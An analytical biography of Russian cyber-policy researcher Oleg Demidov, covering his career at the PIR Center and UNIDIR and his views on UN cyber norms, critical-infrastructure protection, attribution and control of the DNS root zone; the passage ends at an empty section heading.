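# Oleg Demidov: career and views on international information security, Internet governance and automated cyber defence

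## Career: Moscow State University, the PIR Center and the United Nations

Oleg Viktorovich Demidov is a Russian researcher on cyber policy, which covers how states and companies should behave in computer networks and who should run the Internet. From 2012 to 2014 he headed a programme on these questions at the PIR Center, a non-governmental think tank in Moscow. By February 2020 he was a cyber researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He has written mostly about attacks on power plants and other essential systems, control over the Internet's central records, and trust in technology suppliers. Artificial intelligence is only a minor topic in this work.

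### Education and first post

Demidov graduated from Lomonosov Moscow State University and began research on cybersecurity policy and Internet governance in 2011, according to the author's note in *Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Age*, a UNIDIR report he wrote with Persi Paoli. The note does not give the year or subject of his degree. In October 2013 he published *Новый приоритет для российской публичной дипломатии* ("A New Priority for Russian Public Diplomacy") in the journal of MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow. The Russian author's note there lists him as a postgraduate student at MGIMO, but the English note does not. Later biographies from the PIR Center and UNIDIR mention no further degree, so it is unclear whether he finished his postgraduate studies.

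Demidov's earliest dated post was junior research fellow at the PIR Center. He signed with that title in May 2012 in *Кибербезопасность и управление интернетом* ("Cybersecurity and Internet Governance"), his report for the Swiss Russian-language outlet Nasha Gazeta on a Geneva seminar that the Center had organised (Demidov, 2012).

### Why a nuclear think tank took up the Internet

The PIR Center was founded in 1994. PIR is the Russian abbreviation for "Center for Political Research of Russia", and the centre became known for its work on nuclear non-proliferation and arms control. It took up information security in the late 1990s and in 2001 published a collective monograph, *Information Challenges to National and International Security*, which it describes as the first comprehensive Russian study of the subject. The programme that Demidov later ran started in 2011.

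PIR Center's archived programme page, *Global Internet Governance and International Information Security Program*, links the programme's timing to the WikiLeaks disclosures and Stuxnet. Stuxnet was a computer worm that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009–2010 and, according to Demidov's 2013 article, destroyed more than 100 centrifuges. Because PIR Center studied the spread of nuclear weapons, a cyberattack on an enrichment plant fell within its field.

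Although non-governmental, the PIR Center had close links with government. It presented its 2001 monograph at the Russian Foreign Ministry's press centre. According to PIR Center's *The latest issue of "CyberPulse" e-journal* (2015), staff of the ministry's Diplomatic Academy helped prepare Demidov's main report of that year. The centre also had foreign partners. The British Foreign Office backed a seminar in October 2012, and ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the Internet's names and addresses, later supported the English translation of a volume containing an article by Demidov. The connections with the ministry and ICANN are relevant to assessing his views on Russian diplomacy and ICANN, though neither shows that a sponsor shaped what he wrote.

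### What the programme's name means

The programme's title combined "international information security" and "global Internet governance", though their order varies between documents. "International information security" is a Russian diplomatic term and is not a synonym for cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity in the usual Western sense means stopping people from breaking into computer systems, stealing from them or disabling them. Demidov explained to his Swiss readers in 2012 that information security as Moscow understands it includes all this and adds psychological operations, electronic warfare, control over the media and ideological dominance. The official definition, in a presidential decree of April 2021 quoted in PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, describes a condition of the global information space in which peace, security and stability hold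 on the basis of international law and equal partnership. The difference from the Western concept is clearer in Russia's lists of threats. Its latest draft of a UN convention, from 2023, includes both cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the spread of information that harms the "spiritual, moral, and cultural foundations" of states.

A call to protest that spreads over a social network breaks into nobody's computer, so it is not a security matter under the narrow term, though it can be under the broad one. Giles (2012), in *Russia's Public Stance on Cyberspace Issues*, described the same gap from outside Russia. He wrote that Moscow is deeply concerned about the uncontrolled exchange of information and treats the sovereignty of a "national internet" as a security question. He argued that this difference undermines attempts to agree on common rules, however often Russia proposes them.

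Multistakeholder governance of the Internet means that governments share decisions with companies and civil society. At the 2012 seminar Mikhail Yakushev, who chaired the PIR Center's council, called it the only workable answer to who should govern the Internet. Markus Kummer of the Internet Society, a body that promotes an open Internet, said that engineers and other technical experts increasingly count as a fourth party with equal standing. In the article, which is largely a report of Yakushev's talk, Demidov listed Russia's partial disregard of the multistakeholder model among the country's main problems. Government offices had drafted Russia's first convention text in 2011 without involving companies, outside experts or non-governmental organisations, and it met with distrust abroad.

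The programme used the Russian state's vocabulary but recommended a way of making decisions that the state did not follow. Knowing about this unusual position makes Demidov's later work easier to understand.

### Running the programme, 2012–2014

Demidov rose quickly. PIR Center's *New thematic issue of Security Index journal, No. 1 (104), Spring 2013* (2012), a press notice from December 2012, listed him as coordinator of the project. He was "programme coordinator" in an August 2013 notice (PIR Center, 2013) and "programme director" by October 2014 (PIR Center, 2014). The centre's later biographies simplify this, stating that he ran the programme in 2012–2014. Since he was still signing as a junior fellow in May 2012, he probably took over in the second half of that year, unless he held both titles at once.

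Much of the work consisted of organizing meetings and courses. In May 2013, more than 50 specialists, including some from ICANN and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), met to discuss what a contentious 2012 treaty conference in Dubai meant for Russian interests. In March 2014, fourteen young experts from Russia and five other post-Soviet states attended a three-day course in Moscow.

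That October the centre held two days of lectures, called the CyberModule, as part of its international school on global security. The 23 students were mostly junior diplomats, officials and academics, from as far away as Mongolia. Demidov lectured alongside people from Cisco, Kaspersky Lab, ICANN, the registry for the .ru domain and the Russian electronic communications industry, so the students heard from several of the groups that the multistakeholder model is meant to bring together. A separate round table covered the prevention of military conflict in the information space.

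The programme also published research papers and a bimonthly electronic journal, *The CyberPulse*. The fourteenth issue, for March–April 2015, covered an intergovernmental cyberspace conference in The Hague and included an article on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyberattack. At six issues a year, the first would have appeared at the start of 2013, when Demidov was running the programme.

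According to PIR Center, Demidov wrote for *Security Index*, its journal on international security. No available biography or notice says that he edited any of the centre's publications. The journal's first issue of 2013, "Global Security in the Digital Age", came out of his project, and Yakushev wrote the editorial. Demidov's own article covered social networks in national and international security, including their part in the Arab Spring. That subject belongs to information security in the broad Russian sense, but would be unusual in a computer security journal. PIR Center's *Global Internet Governance and Cyber Security* (2017), a collection of translated articles, lists two other people as editors and Demidov only as a contributor.

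### Expert roles outside the centre

In July 2013 Demidov attended ICANN's public meeting in Durban, South Africa, on a fellowship for younger people in Internet governance. He was one of 29 fellows from 25 countries and, according to the PIR Center, the third Russian ever to receive the fellowship. He attended more than 30 sessions.

One dispute at that meeting shows how this kind of governance works. The retailer Amazon had applied to run a new top-level domain, .amazon. Brazil, Argentina and Peru objected that a company would then monopolise the name of a region, which their own tourism and investment bodies might want to use. ICANN's committee of governments opposed the application. Governments had a strong say, but they exercised it through a corporation's procedure rather than in a treaty negotiation.

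Demidov's *Global Internet Governance and International Security in the Field of ICT Use* (2015) opens with the fullest list of his outside roles. ("ICT", for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for computers, networks and software.) He is listed as a member of the research advisory body of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, an independent international panel, and as a research collaborator with ICANN and the Russian technical community. The list also includes regular participation in conferences, among them the NETmundial summit and the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting open to governments, firms and civil society. These roles are not equally significant, since taking part in a conference shows only that someone knows the debate. The list gives no details of his contribution to the commission's research.

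### Consultant, and perhaps teacher

Alexandra Kulikova took over the programme in 2015. By May of that year PIR Center was naming her as its coordinator and as the contact for *The CyberPulse*, with Demidov as a consultant. In that role he published the 2015 report, with contributions from a working group of the centre's advisory board. PIR Center's *International Information Security, Cyber Threats, and Impact of Emerging Technologies* also credits him with a 2016 book, which has a very similar title and may well be a later edition of the report. The 2017 collection still lists him as a consultant.

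The only hint that Demidov taught comes from a panel on global rules for cyberspace in December 2017. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, listed him as a speaker and "a professor at the Higher School of Economics", a large university in Moscow. No second source for this post has turned up, and his UNIDIR biography does not include it. It is plausible that he did some teaching there, but the rank is doubtful because he had been a postgraduate student four years earlier and event pages often use "professor" for anyone who teaches.

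### UNIDIR and the UN negotiations

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, funded by voluntary contributions. The PIR Center had dealt with it for years. According to PIR Center (2015), the two held a panel in Geneva with a local security policy centre in June 2015, and the organisers presented Demidov's report there. The notice lists Kulikova among the speakers but not Demidov, so the event is evidence of a link between the institutions, but how he came to UNIDIR can only be guessed.

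He joined UNIDIR before February 2020, the month under which the policy tracker Digital Watch (2020) lists his UNIDIR report on supply chains. The report lists him as a cyber researcher in the institute's Security and Technology Programme. According to the Geneva Internet Platform, this programme has supported both of the UN's negotiating groups on ICTs and international security.

The older of the two was the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the UN set up in 2004 on Russia's initiative. It had experts from 15 states at first, later from 20 and then 25. It worked on and off until 2021 and produced its most important report in 2015. Its main product was a list of voluntary cyber norms. Demidov and Persi Paoli describe norms as shared expectations of appropriate behaviour. One of the GGE's norms is that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but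 the list sets no penalty for doing so.

The Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) began work in 2019, again at Russia's urging. It was open to every UN member state, and companies and non-governmental organisations also took part. The group built on the GGE's norms and produced a directory of contacts, launched in 2024, so that computer incident teams in different countries can reach one another. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure because it lowers the risk that states misread each other. The group finished in mid-2025, and a permanent UN mechanism has replaced it. According to PIR Center, Russia still wants legally binding rules, while many Western states prefer voluntary ones.

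Both groups were at work in early 2020, which put Demidov close to the negotiations he had followed from Moscow. As a UNIDIR researcher, he was now writing for delegations on every side of the argument, whereas in 2013 he had urged experts to give Russian diplomacy support that reflected Russian national interests.

Demidov's last dated appearance is on a lunchtime panel at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 24 February 2020, with speakers from Microsoft, Huawei and the British Foreign Office. The announcement, UNIDIR's *Supply Chain Security in the Digital Age* (2020), lists him only as co-author of the report. His documented career ends there, so it is unclear how long he stayed at UNIDIR.

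The Russian International Affairs Council's *Experts* page still lists Demidov as the PIR Center's programme coordinator, although Kulikova had taken over that job by 2015. Demidov is also easy to confuse with Oleg Shakirov, another PIR Center consultant, who writes on digital diplomacy. The PIR Center's *Shakirov, Oleg I* describes a different career, including work at Moscow's Center for Strategic Research from 2016 to 2019.

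## Rules for states in cyberspace and the protection of critical infrastructure

When Demidov wrote about cyberattacks in the MGIMO journal in October 2013, international law had almost no rules on using software to damage the systems that run power grids, air traffic control or nuclear plants. His four-page article is mostly based on Stuxnet. He thought that similar tools could already wreck the turbines of a nuclear power station, and that the harm would cross borders, as it did after the Fukushima accident of 2011. He also thought the potential of such software was close to that of weapons of mass destruction, which was an exaggeration, since Stuxnet broke centrifuges and killed nobody.

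### A narrow rule for nuclear plants

In September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan jointly sent the UN a code of conduct, and that autumn Russia published its concept for a full convention on international information security. Demidov thought the convention would be a step forward, but he also thought it had stalled, because conferences in London in 2011 and Budapest in 2012 had shown that Western governments would not sign anything so broad.

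So Demidov proposed a narrower legal mechanism that would cover only cyberattacks on the civilian nuclear industry, where he believed states were closest to agreement. Negotiators could build it partly by adapting the humanitarian law in the Hague and Geneva Conventions and their protocols, which forbid attacks on civilian objects in war.

Focusing on nuclear plants makes sense as a negotiating tactic, because they are few and easy to identify, and hardly any government wants to defend the right to attack one. Humanitarian law is a poorer fit. It applies in armed conflict, where a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already gives nuclear power stations special protection. Stuxnet hit Natanz in peacetime, so a rule taken from the laws of war would not have covered the attack that prompted the article unless states agreed to extend it.

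Demidov saw 2013–2014 as the turning point for such a rule. Then Russia annexed Crimea, and its security talks with the West largely stopped.

### Who did it?

Any such rule depends on attribution. In the 2013 article, Demidov claimed that investigators could not reliably trace an attack to its author, and that even when they could identify its origin, no legal procedure existed for holding a person responsible, let alone a state. In his 2015 PIR Center report, he concluded that international law therefore leaves the governments behind such attacks unpunished.

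The report also covers the opposite danger, that states blame the wrong country. Demidov imagined a very fast attack on infrastructure in NATO countries, routed through servers in Russia and with fragments of Cyrillic text in its code. NATO had decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could in some cases trigger collective defence, including with conventional weapons. Leaders would have to decide how to respond well before investigators could identify the attacker, and forged evidence could lead nuclear powers to fight each other.

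The scenario is a fair one, but Demidov did not apply the same standard of proof to every state. He wrote that no reliable technical evidence tied Russia to the attacks on Estonia in 2007 or Georgia in 2008, and pointed out that Estonia's incident response team had lacked the skills to trace the attack and never issued a technical report. Yet his report relies on press accounts and leaks to describe Stuxnet as part of an American programme, and adds that nobody has refuted the accusations against the United States. He may well be right about Stuxnet, but if leaks and indirect technical evidence are enough to attribute an attack to the United States, they should also count as evidence against Russia.

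Demidov proposed a new forum where states would work on attribution with the engineers who maintain the Internet's standards, such as those in the Internet Engineering Task Force. Governments have attributed attacks without such a forum. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for the destructive NotPetya malware, and naming culprits has since become routine. The technical problem Demidov described has therefore eased considerably, but the legal problem largely remains because no international body can test an accusation and make its finding binding on the accused.

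### Russia, China and the United States

Demidov's most detailed account of the politics is a talk he gave on 29 September 2015 to the PIR Center's Trialogue Club, with many diplomats in the audience. Demidov (2015), in *Russia-China-United States*, argued that these three states were the smallest group able to change how states behave in cyberspace. He chose them for their military and technical strength. He told a Philippine diplomat that the European Union would replace Russia if the choice were based on contribution to the Internet economy.

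In Demidov's account, Russia wanted sovereign control over the networks on its territory, a mandatory ban on cyber conflict, new binding treaties, and control over content that crosses borders and affects politics. China backed these aims to some extent. The United States and its NATO allies thought existing law was enough and were working out for themselves when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack. The United States also drew a distinction that Russia did not stress between spying for national security, which it accepted as normal, and stealing trade secrets, which it wanted China to stop.

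No three-way talks existed, so Demidov compared the three bilateral deals.

| Agreement | What it contained | Demidov's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–United States, June 2013 | A line between senior officials, a round-the-clock channel using the cold-war nuclear risk centres, data exchange between incident teams, a working group | Practical, and a model for others, but frozen after Crimea |
| Russia–China, May 2015 | About 15 areas of cooperation, with no technical mechanisms | Mainly a declaration of shared views |
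| China–United States, September 2015 | A promise not to steal trade secrets, with no monitoring | A breakthrough, held up by the threat of sanctions |

Demidov called the Russia–China agreement broad and "highly ideological", though Russian commentators had good reason to celebrate it. He thought it recorded both governments' wish to put key Internet infrastructure under intergovernmental control and might later serve as a framework for specific agreements, but it gave technical staff nothing to do. He also did not treat the two countries as natural allies in this field, noting that Kaspersky Lab kept reporting Chinese malware and attacks of Chinese origin.

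Demidov preferred the Russian–American deal because it left out content and kept engineers in daily contact. He thought such contact builds trust, unlike a clause nobody uses. Andrey Krutskikh, the Kremlin's envoy on information security, had said that the emergency channel was in high demand during the Sochi Olympics of February 2014, when the Games' systems were under attack. Weeks later the working group stopped, followed by the rest of the cooperation. Daily contact between technicians evidently did not survive a political crisis, although Demidov could answer that the arrangement was less than a year old.

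Demidov suggested that the three powers adopt a common classification of critical infrastructure, jointly investigate attacks that pass through several countries, and, as a distant goal, voluntarily limit offensive operations. He thought companies could broker the agreement. Microsoft had published its own list of norms that year, and he believed it had earned a place in the talks because it had needed to patch almost every workstation in the world against a flaw that Stuxnet used.

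### The 2015 report: an agreed vocabulary

The report Demidov had published a few months earlier is more systematic. It opens with a map of expected threats and policy goals up to 2025, and chapters II to IV cover vocabulary, critical infrastructure and military use.

Demidov started with terminology because disputes over it had already held up agreements between Russia and the United States. Officials had meant to sign them at a summit in Mexico in June 2012. The disputes, he wrote, delayed the signing by a year, and the new channels had little time to become established before relations collapsed. Official definitions show how Russian and Western terminology differ. Germany's 2011 strategy defines cyberspace as IT systems linked on a global scale and excludes isolated ones. The 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes Russia and China, defines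 an "information space" that includes effects on individual and social consciousness. Within Russia, a draft cybersecurity strategy from the upper house of parliament used terms that conflicted with the state's own doctrine.

Demidov advised taking definitions out of the talks on cooperation, so that a dispute over a word could no longer block agreement on a hotline. Meanwhile, experts would draw up a non-binding UN list of terms by 2017–2018. As a last resort, states could borrow technical definitions from standards bodies. He favoured the neutral phrase "security of and in the use of" ICTs for the subject as a whole.

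The UN never adopted the list, but the phrase became part of the official title of the second Open-ended Working Group. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) traces the group's work from 2021 to 2025. Demidov did not coin the phrase, but he had chosen the wording that both camps could accept.

### Nuclear plants again, and a job for the IAEA

The chapter on critical infrastructure revisits the 2013 idea with more evidence. In 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States and disabled a digital safety monitor for almost five hours, while staff relied on an analogue backup. In 2012 the Shamoon virus may have infected up to 30,000 devices at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which shut its corporate network for ten days.

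States could hardly promise to spare critical infrastructure without agreeing on what it was. The United States counted 16 sectors and Russia 50 types of facility. Demidov proposed keeping only the 10 to 12 categories that the main national lists share. In the Trialogue talk he gave the example of banks, which Russia had asked the GGE to name as off limits in its 2015 report. The group declined. In his view, a promise to spare "critical infrastructure" in general stays abstract, but if it named banks, everyone, including the technicians, would know what the obligation is.

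He would have begun with nuclear sites and given the central role to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes and already issued guidance on computer security. It would do three jobs in sequence:

1. It would keep a confidential database of computer incidents at nuclear facilities.
2. With the database in place, it would put states under attack in touch with security companies and government experts.
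3. In the medium term, it would coordinate a framework agreement on protecting such facilities, whose contents he thought it premature to discuss.

Demidov argues for starting with nuclear plants because a single successful attack could do so much harm and because states already accept international rules for nuclear sites. He takes this position even though the American figures in the report show only 6 recorded attacks on nuclear plants, against 82 in energy and 29 in water supply.

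Demidov's example of Stuxnet is unconvincing. He wrote that with such a database, Iran could have turned quickly to the IAEA for help, even in confidence. But Iran was then in a bitter dispute with the agency over enrichment at Natanz, and it seems unlikely that the government would have disclosed the plant's computer faults to the agency's inspectors. The idea is much better suited to countries like Bangladesh or Turkey, which are building their first reactors with few specialists. No framework agreement of this kind has followed.

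### Aggression by computer

The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack" but defines neither that term nor "aggression". For aggression, lawyers use a General Assembly resolution of December 1974 that lists seven kinds of act, none of which involves a computer network. Demidov wanted the Assembly to add a paragraph on aggression by means of ICTs. Failing that, states could agree on how to read the existing paragraph (g), which deals with armed bands sent by a state.

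A second benefit, in his view, was that the International Criminal Court could try such cases if its statute were changed in parallel, since it borrowed its definition of aggression from the same resolution. The court's rulings bind its members, and even opening an investigation would set a precedent.

The court gained jurisdiction over aggression in July 2018, a little later than the earliest date he gave. The Assembly has not changed the 1974 text. Russia, China and the United States, which he called the minimum group for changing anything, are not members of the court, and it generally cannot try nationals of non-members for aggression. A better definition might still have helped diplomats arguing about a particular attack, but it would have done little to deter these three countries, the strongest cyber powers.

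### Four forecasts and what happened

The map at the front of the report gives dates for four threats. Most policy writers avoid doing this, and Demidov deserves some credit for making forecasts that can be proved wrong.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a cyber espionage operation against critical infrastructure directly causing deaths in 2016–2017. The closest case was the Triton malware, which intruders planted in the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt.

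The forecast for 2018–2020, in which national Internet economies stagnate and the global sector slows because policy has fragmented the network, was wrong. Governments did move towards fragmentation, and Russia passed its "sovereign Internet" law in 2019, but the shared system of names and addresses stayed intact. The pandemic then pushed more of the economy online than ever.

**2019–2020: a state answers a hostile cyber operation, allegedly by another state, with military force.** This came close to happening in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza and said it had housed Hamas's cyber operatives. But Hamas governed Gaza without being a state, and the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the cyberattack did not start the fighting.

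The forecast for 2021–2022 was that an international crisis would lead to deliberate cyber operations that killed people and did massive damage to critical infrastructure. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and cyber operations accompanied it. In the first hours, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and Western governments blamed Russia. However, missiles and shells, rather than cyber operations, killed people and wrecked power stations.

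On a strict reading, none of the four predictions came true. Demidov was fairly good on politics, expecting a grave crisis in the early 2020s and a growing readiness to respond to hackers with bombs. But he overestimated the physical harm that software does by itself, the same mistake as in the 2013 comparison with weapons of mass destruction. This matters for his wider argument because much of the urgency behind a special treaty comes from the idea that cyber weapons are nearly in that class.

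### What the UN had built by 2026

Two of the goals in Demidov's report now have counterparts in practice. He wanted a permanent UN forum to discuss norms, prevent the military use of ICTs and restrict cyber warfare, and to engage all stakeholder groups in doing so. The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security held its first substantive meeting on 20–24 July 2026. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as permanent, open and inclusive, with state-led discussions.

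The Global Mechanism has two thematic groups, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Australia and Egypt lead the group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the skills and resources that states need to protect it.

The participation of non-state groups is more doubtful. States can object to an organisation's accreditation, and have done so for several organisations. Some governments complained in July that this shuts out expertise, while others replied that the agreed rules allow it and that it keeps politics out of the talks. The chair still held an online dialogue with non-state groups on 17 July, where the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026) delivered a statement, and the plenary set aside time for another. This is a much smaller role than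 Demidov had in mind for companies and engineers. It is close to the Russian position as he described it in the report, which is that states may consult others but make the decisions themselves.

Demidov's other goal was a binding treaty on cybercrime and cyber terrorism, with real-time exchange of data across borders, 24-hour hotlines and a role for private firms in investigations. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which grew out of a Russian initiative and gives investigators a legal route to electronic evidence and criminal proceeds held abroad. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), each party must be able to intercept Internet traffic in real time, or have providers do it, and keep the data for at least 90 days.

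The convention only partly matches Demidov's title, because it covers offences such as hacking and fraud but not terrorism. It is also not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, and the United States has not signed. Russia plans to ratify with reservations. The old dispute over terminology also continued throughout the process. According to Meduza, Russia called its 2016 draft a convention on "cybercrime", changed the term to "information crime" a year later, and eventually objected to "cybercrime".

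### Can anyone verify a treaty, and would it license censorship?

The treaty Demidov cared about most, a ban on using ICTs for military and political ends, does not exist. The usual objection is that compliance could not be verified. Inspectors can count missiles, but malicious code can be stored on any laptop and copied in seconds, and a tool for testing one's own defences works just as well against somebody else's.

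Demidov largely accepted this. He wrote in the report that progress on a ban would be difficult until states solved attribution, and that discussing norms nobody can enforce could discredit the whole idea. He replied that attribution and confidence-building should come first, then the treaty. He also used the objection against the Western position. Humanitarian law keeps the peace with the help of inspections, arms limits and hotlines, and cyberspace had none of these, so he considered it premature, and possibly dangerous, for states to apply the laws of war there by their own interpretation. This is a good argument about missing safeguards but a weaker one for a treaty, because states can set up hotlines and incident reporting without one.

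In the Trialogue talk, Demidov offered a different answer, suggesting that a promise might not need inspectors if breaking it costs money. He argued that China would keep its word on trade secrets because Washington had threatened its companies with sanctions, and security firms had already seen a sharp fall in attacks. The deal was then four days old. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign of commercial hacking, and the Justice Department accused China of breaking the 2015 promise. The threat of sanctions may have paused the hacking, but it did not remove the need for verification.

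The censorship objection is more serious, and Demidov was less consistent on it. He reported the Western complaint that Russia's 2011 draft would curtail freedoms on the Internet but did not really answer it. His best answer is indirect. He praised the Russian–American agreements for dropping content and covering only infrastructure, and a treaty on those lines would give governments very little basis for censorship.

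But when a Kazakh diplomat asked about recruitment by the Islamic State, Demidov supported international agreements against extremist content, at the UN if possible, alongside state-run counter-propaganda. Asked next whether the West was changing its mind on content, he conceded that it would be "horribly difficult" to find a definition that Russian, American and European police could all accept and that did not infringe free speech. He expected the terrorist threat to push governments to try anyway.

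Russia has since drafted its own protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, which would cover extremism, public disorder, offences involving "historical content" and, under a catch-all, other harmful acts committed through ICTs (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China's draft would criminalise the intentional spread of false information with the help of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, asking for proof of a gap before new offences are written. States are due to discuss a protocol in January 2027.

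These drafts show that a narrow treaty may later be widened. They don't prove that every binding treaty leads to censorship, and the convention itself came out much narrower than Russia had asked. Demidov's advice to leave content out works only as long as the parties follow it. He had hoped that the government now pressing hardest to put content back in would lead on rules for nuclear plants.

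## Control of the Internet's core and trust in technology suppliers

Demidov wrote at length about two ways states depend on technology they do not control, even when nobody is attacking them. Every country relies on the DNS root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .ru and .org, which an American company maintains. Every country also buys hardware and software from foreign companies, whose own suppliers it usually cannot name. He wanted to know whom governments could reasonably trust to maintain the root zone and to supply their technology.

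### Changing the root zone before 2016

Suppose that in 2015 the registry for .ru wanted to move the domain to new servers. Until the root zone listed the new addresses, computers elsewhere had no reliable way to find them. Demidov described the procedure in an article that PIR Center included in its 2017 collection:

1. The registry sent its request to ICANN, which performed the IANA functions, the Internet's central record-keeping, under a contract with the US government. ICANN staff reviewed the request and checked it technically.
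2. ICANN passed the request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the US Commerce Department. The NTIA supervised the procedure and authorised the change.
3. Verisign, under its own agreement with the Commerce Department, edited the root zone file and sent the new version to the 13 root servers, which answer queries from the rest of the Internet.
4. ICANN, also with the NTIA's authorisation, updated the public database showing who runs each top-level domain.

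The NTIA's check was mostly clerical, but it gave one government a part in every other country's changes.

Verisign generated the file on a "hidden master", a server without a public DNS record, and distributed it every 12 hours whether or not anything had changed. Demidov objected that outsiders knew so little about this server, though hidden masters are normal practice. Verisign answered only to the US government for this work, its agreement did not mention the server, and nobody outside could tell whether an independent auditor ever examined it. By contrast, engineers could read detailed descriptions of the ceremonies for updating the main cryptographic key that protects the root zone.

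### "Control is dead, long live control"

In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, the NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global community of stakeholders" and ruled out any successor run by governments. The announcement mentioned Verisign's part only in neutral terms. Demidov thought the handover would be a half-measure unless the US government also gave up its agreement with Verisign, because Verisign did the technical work.

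By October 2015 ICANN, Verisign and the NTIA had agreed, largely in private, that ICANN would hire Verisign directly. The draft contract of June 2016 ran for eight years at $300,000 a year, a sum Demidov called symbolic.

His article "Control is dead, long live control" appeared in September 2016, just before the handover. Its main evidence is Article 8(d) of that draft, which allowed Verisign to suspend its services as far as American law required. Verisign could cut off ICANN's access to the system, refuse ICANN's data, or delay, freeze or delete the root zone file. It had to warn ICANN in advance unless the law forbade it. Demidov concluded that the US government would keep the legal means to take back full control whenever it needed to.

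He was right that American jurisdiction survived, but he made too much of the clause. Verisign is a Delaware company and would have to obey American law without it. He also passed over how much control the US government lost in the handover. Before then, the NTIA had to authorise every change, so an official could block one by doing nothing. Since then, the government has needed a statute, a sanctions order or a court judgment that compels Verisign to act, and lawyers can contest those. The reduction in control may not reassure a government that expects to be under sanctions.

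Russian operators had also prepared for the deletion of .ru from the root zone, as Andrei Kolesnikov, who ran the .ru registry until 2015, explained in the same PIR Center collection. The Moscow exchange MSK-IX compares each new root zone file with the previous one, and an alarm goes off if the Russian entries change without authorisation. It also keeps a duplicate root server with the correct records, to which Russian providers could redirect their customers' queries. Deleting .ru would therefore probably harm foreign visitors to Russian sites more than Russians at home. It would also give every other government a reason to prepare its own duplicate.

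The nearest thing to a test came in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains from the root. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused, saying that ICANN had to stay neutral. In a comment under CircleID's *RCC Pushes for State-Led Internet Governance Ahead of WSIS+20 Review*, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German specialist in Internet governance, cites the refusal as proof that the system is immune to geopolitics. The refusal is good evidence about ICANN, but Demidov's claim was about what American law could force a company to do, and Washington gave no such order in this case.

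ICANN and Verisign signed their contract on 28 September 2016, and the US government's contract with ICANN lapsed days later. Demidov had imagined that after eight years the job of managing the root might pass to a body outside the United States, or that everyone would be content and nothing would change. Murphy (2024), in *Verisign gets eight more years running the root*, reported that Verisign's contract had been renewed for another eight years and that Verisign and its predecessors had managed the root since 1993.

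ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) does not change Section 8, where the draft had the suspension clause. It does partly provide the openness Demidov wanted. From 2025, ICANN and Verisign must test their emergency plans at least every other year and review them together. Verisign must also maintain plans for handing the work to a successor, which ICANN may read in full. Until a handover begins, the public may see only a summary, and only if Verisign agrees.

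### The 2015 proposals

In chapters V and VI of his 2015 report, Demidov proposed that the US government transfer oversight of both the IANA functions and Verisign's work to the multistakeholder community by 2017, with outside audits and public reports. One option was to move Verisign's work to a body outside American jurisdiction. He also suggested dividing up the IANA functions so that there would be less to fight over. The Internet Engineering Task Force would look after the protocol numbers, and the five regional address registries would oversee the allocation of addresses.

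Demidov proposed ending US government oversight of ICANN, but warned that real progress might have to wait until September 2019. The government withdrew in 2016, making this the most successful of his proposals. ICANN remained under US jurisdiction, and by September 2016 he had concluded that the US government would never allow that to change.

In the 2016 article he named RIPE NCC, the regional address registry in Amsterdam, as a possible replacement for Verisign. But RIPE NCC must obey Dutch and European law, and it has frozen the registrations of members under EU sanctions. The change would have moved Russia's dependence from one foreign jurisdiction to another. Any body with servers and staff must be based in some country, and Demidov never explained which country would satisfy everyone.

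Demidov's other two proposals were a permanent executive secretariat for the Internet Governance Forum, which met only once a year, and a treaty on the principles of Internet governance. The secretariat would work all year and prepare the treaty for signature by 2018. He chose the Forum because it was too weak to make decisions, and so no government or company had captured it.

He took the Outer Space Treaty as a model for the treaty because he believed it set out general principles without specific commitments. He was mistaken, as the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit or to claim the Moon. His own list of principles included openness, net neutrality, an undivided network and the multistakeholder approach, which was the point governments disagreed about. In April 2014 the NETmundial summit in São Paulo had already approved a set of principles, but Russia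 refused to support the text, partly because it thought the drafting had not been transparent.

The General Assembly extended the Forum's mandate by ten years in December 2015 and, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, made the Forum permanent in December 2025. The Forum still has no treaty to draft. The General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirms the value of multistakeholder cooperation in one paragraph and the sovereign equality of states in the next, so supporters of either principle can cite it.

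### Where he parted from Moscow

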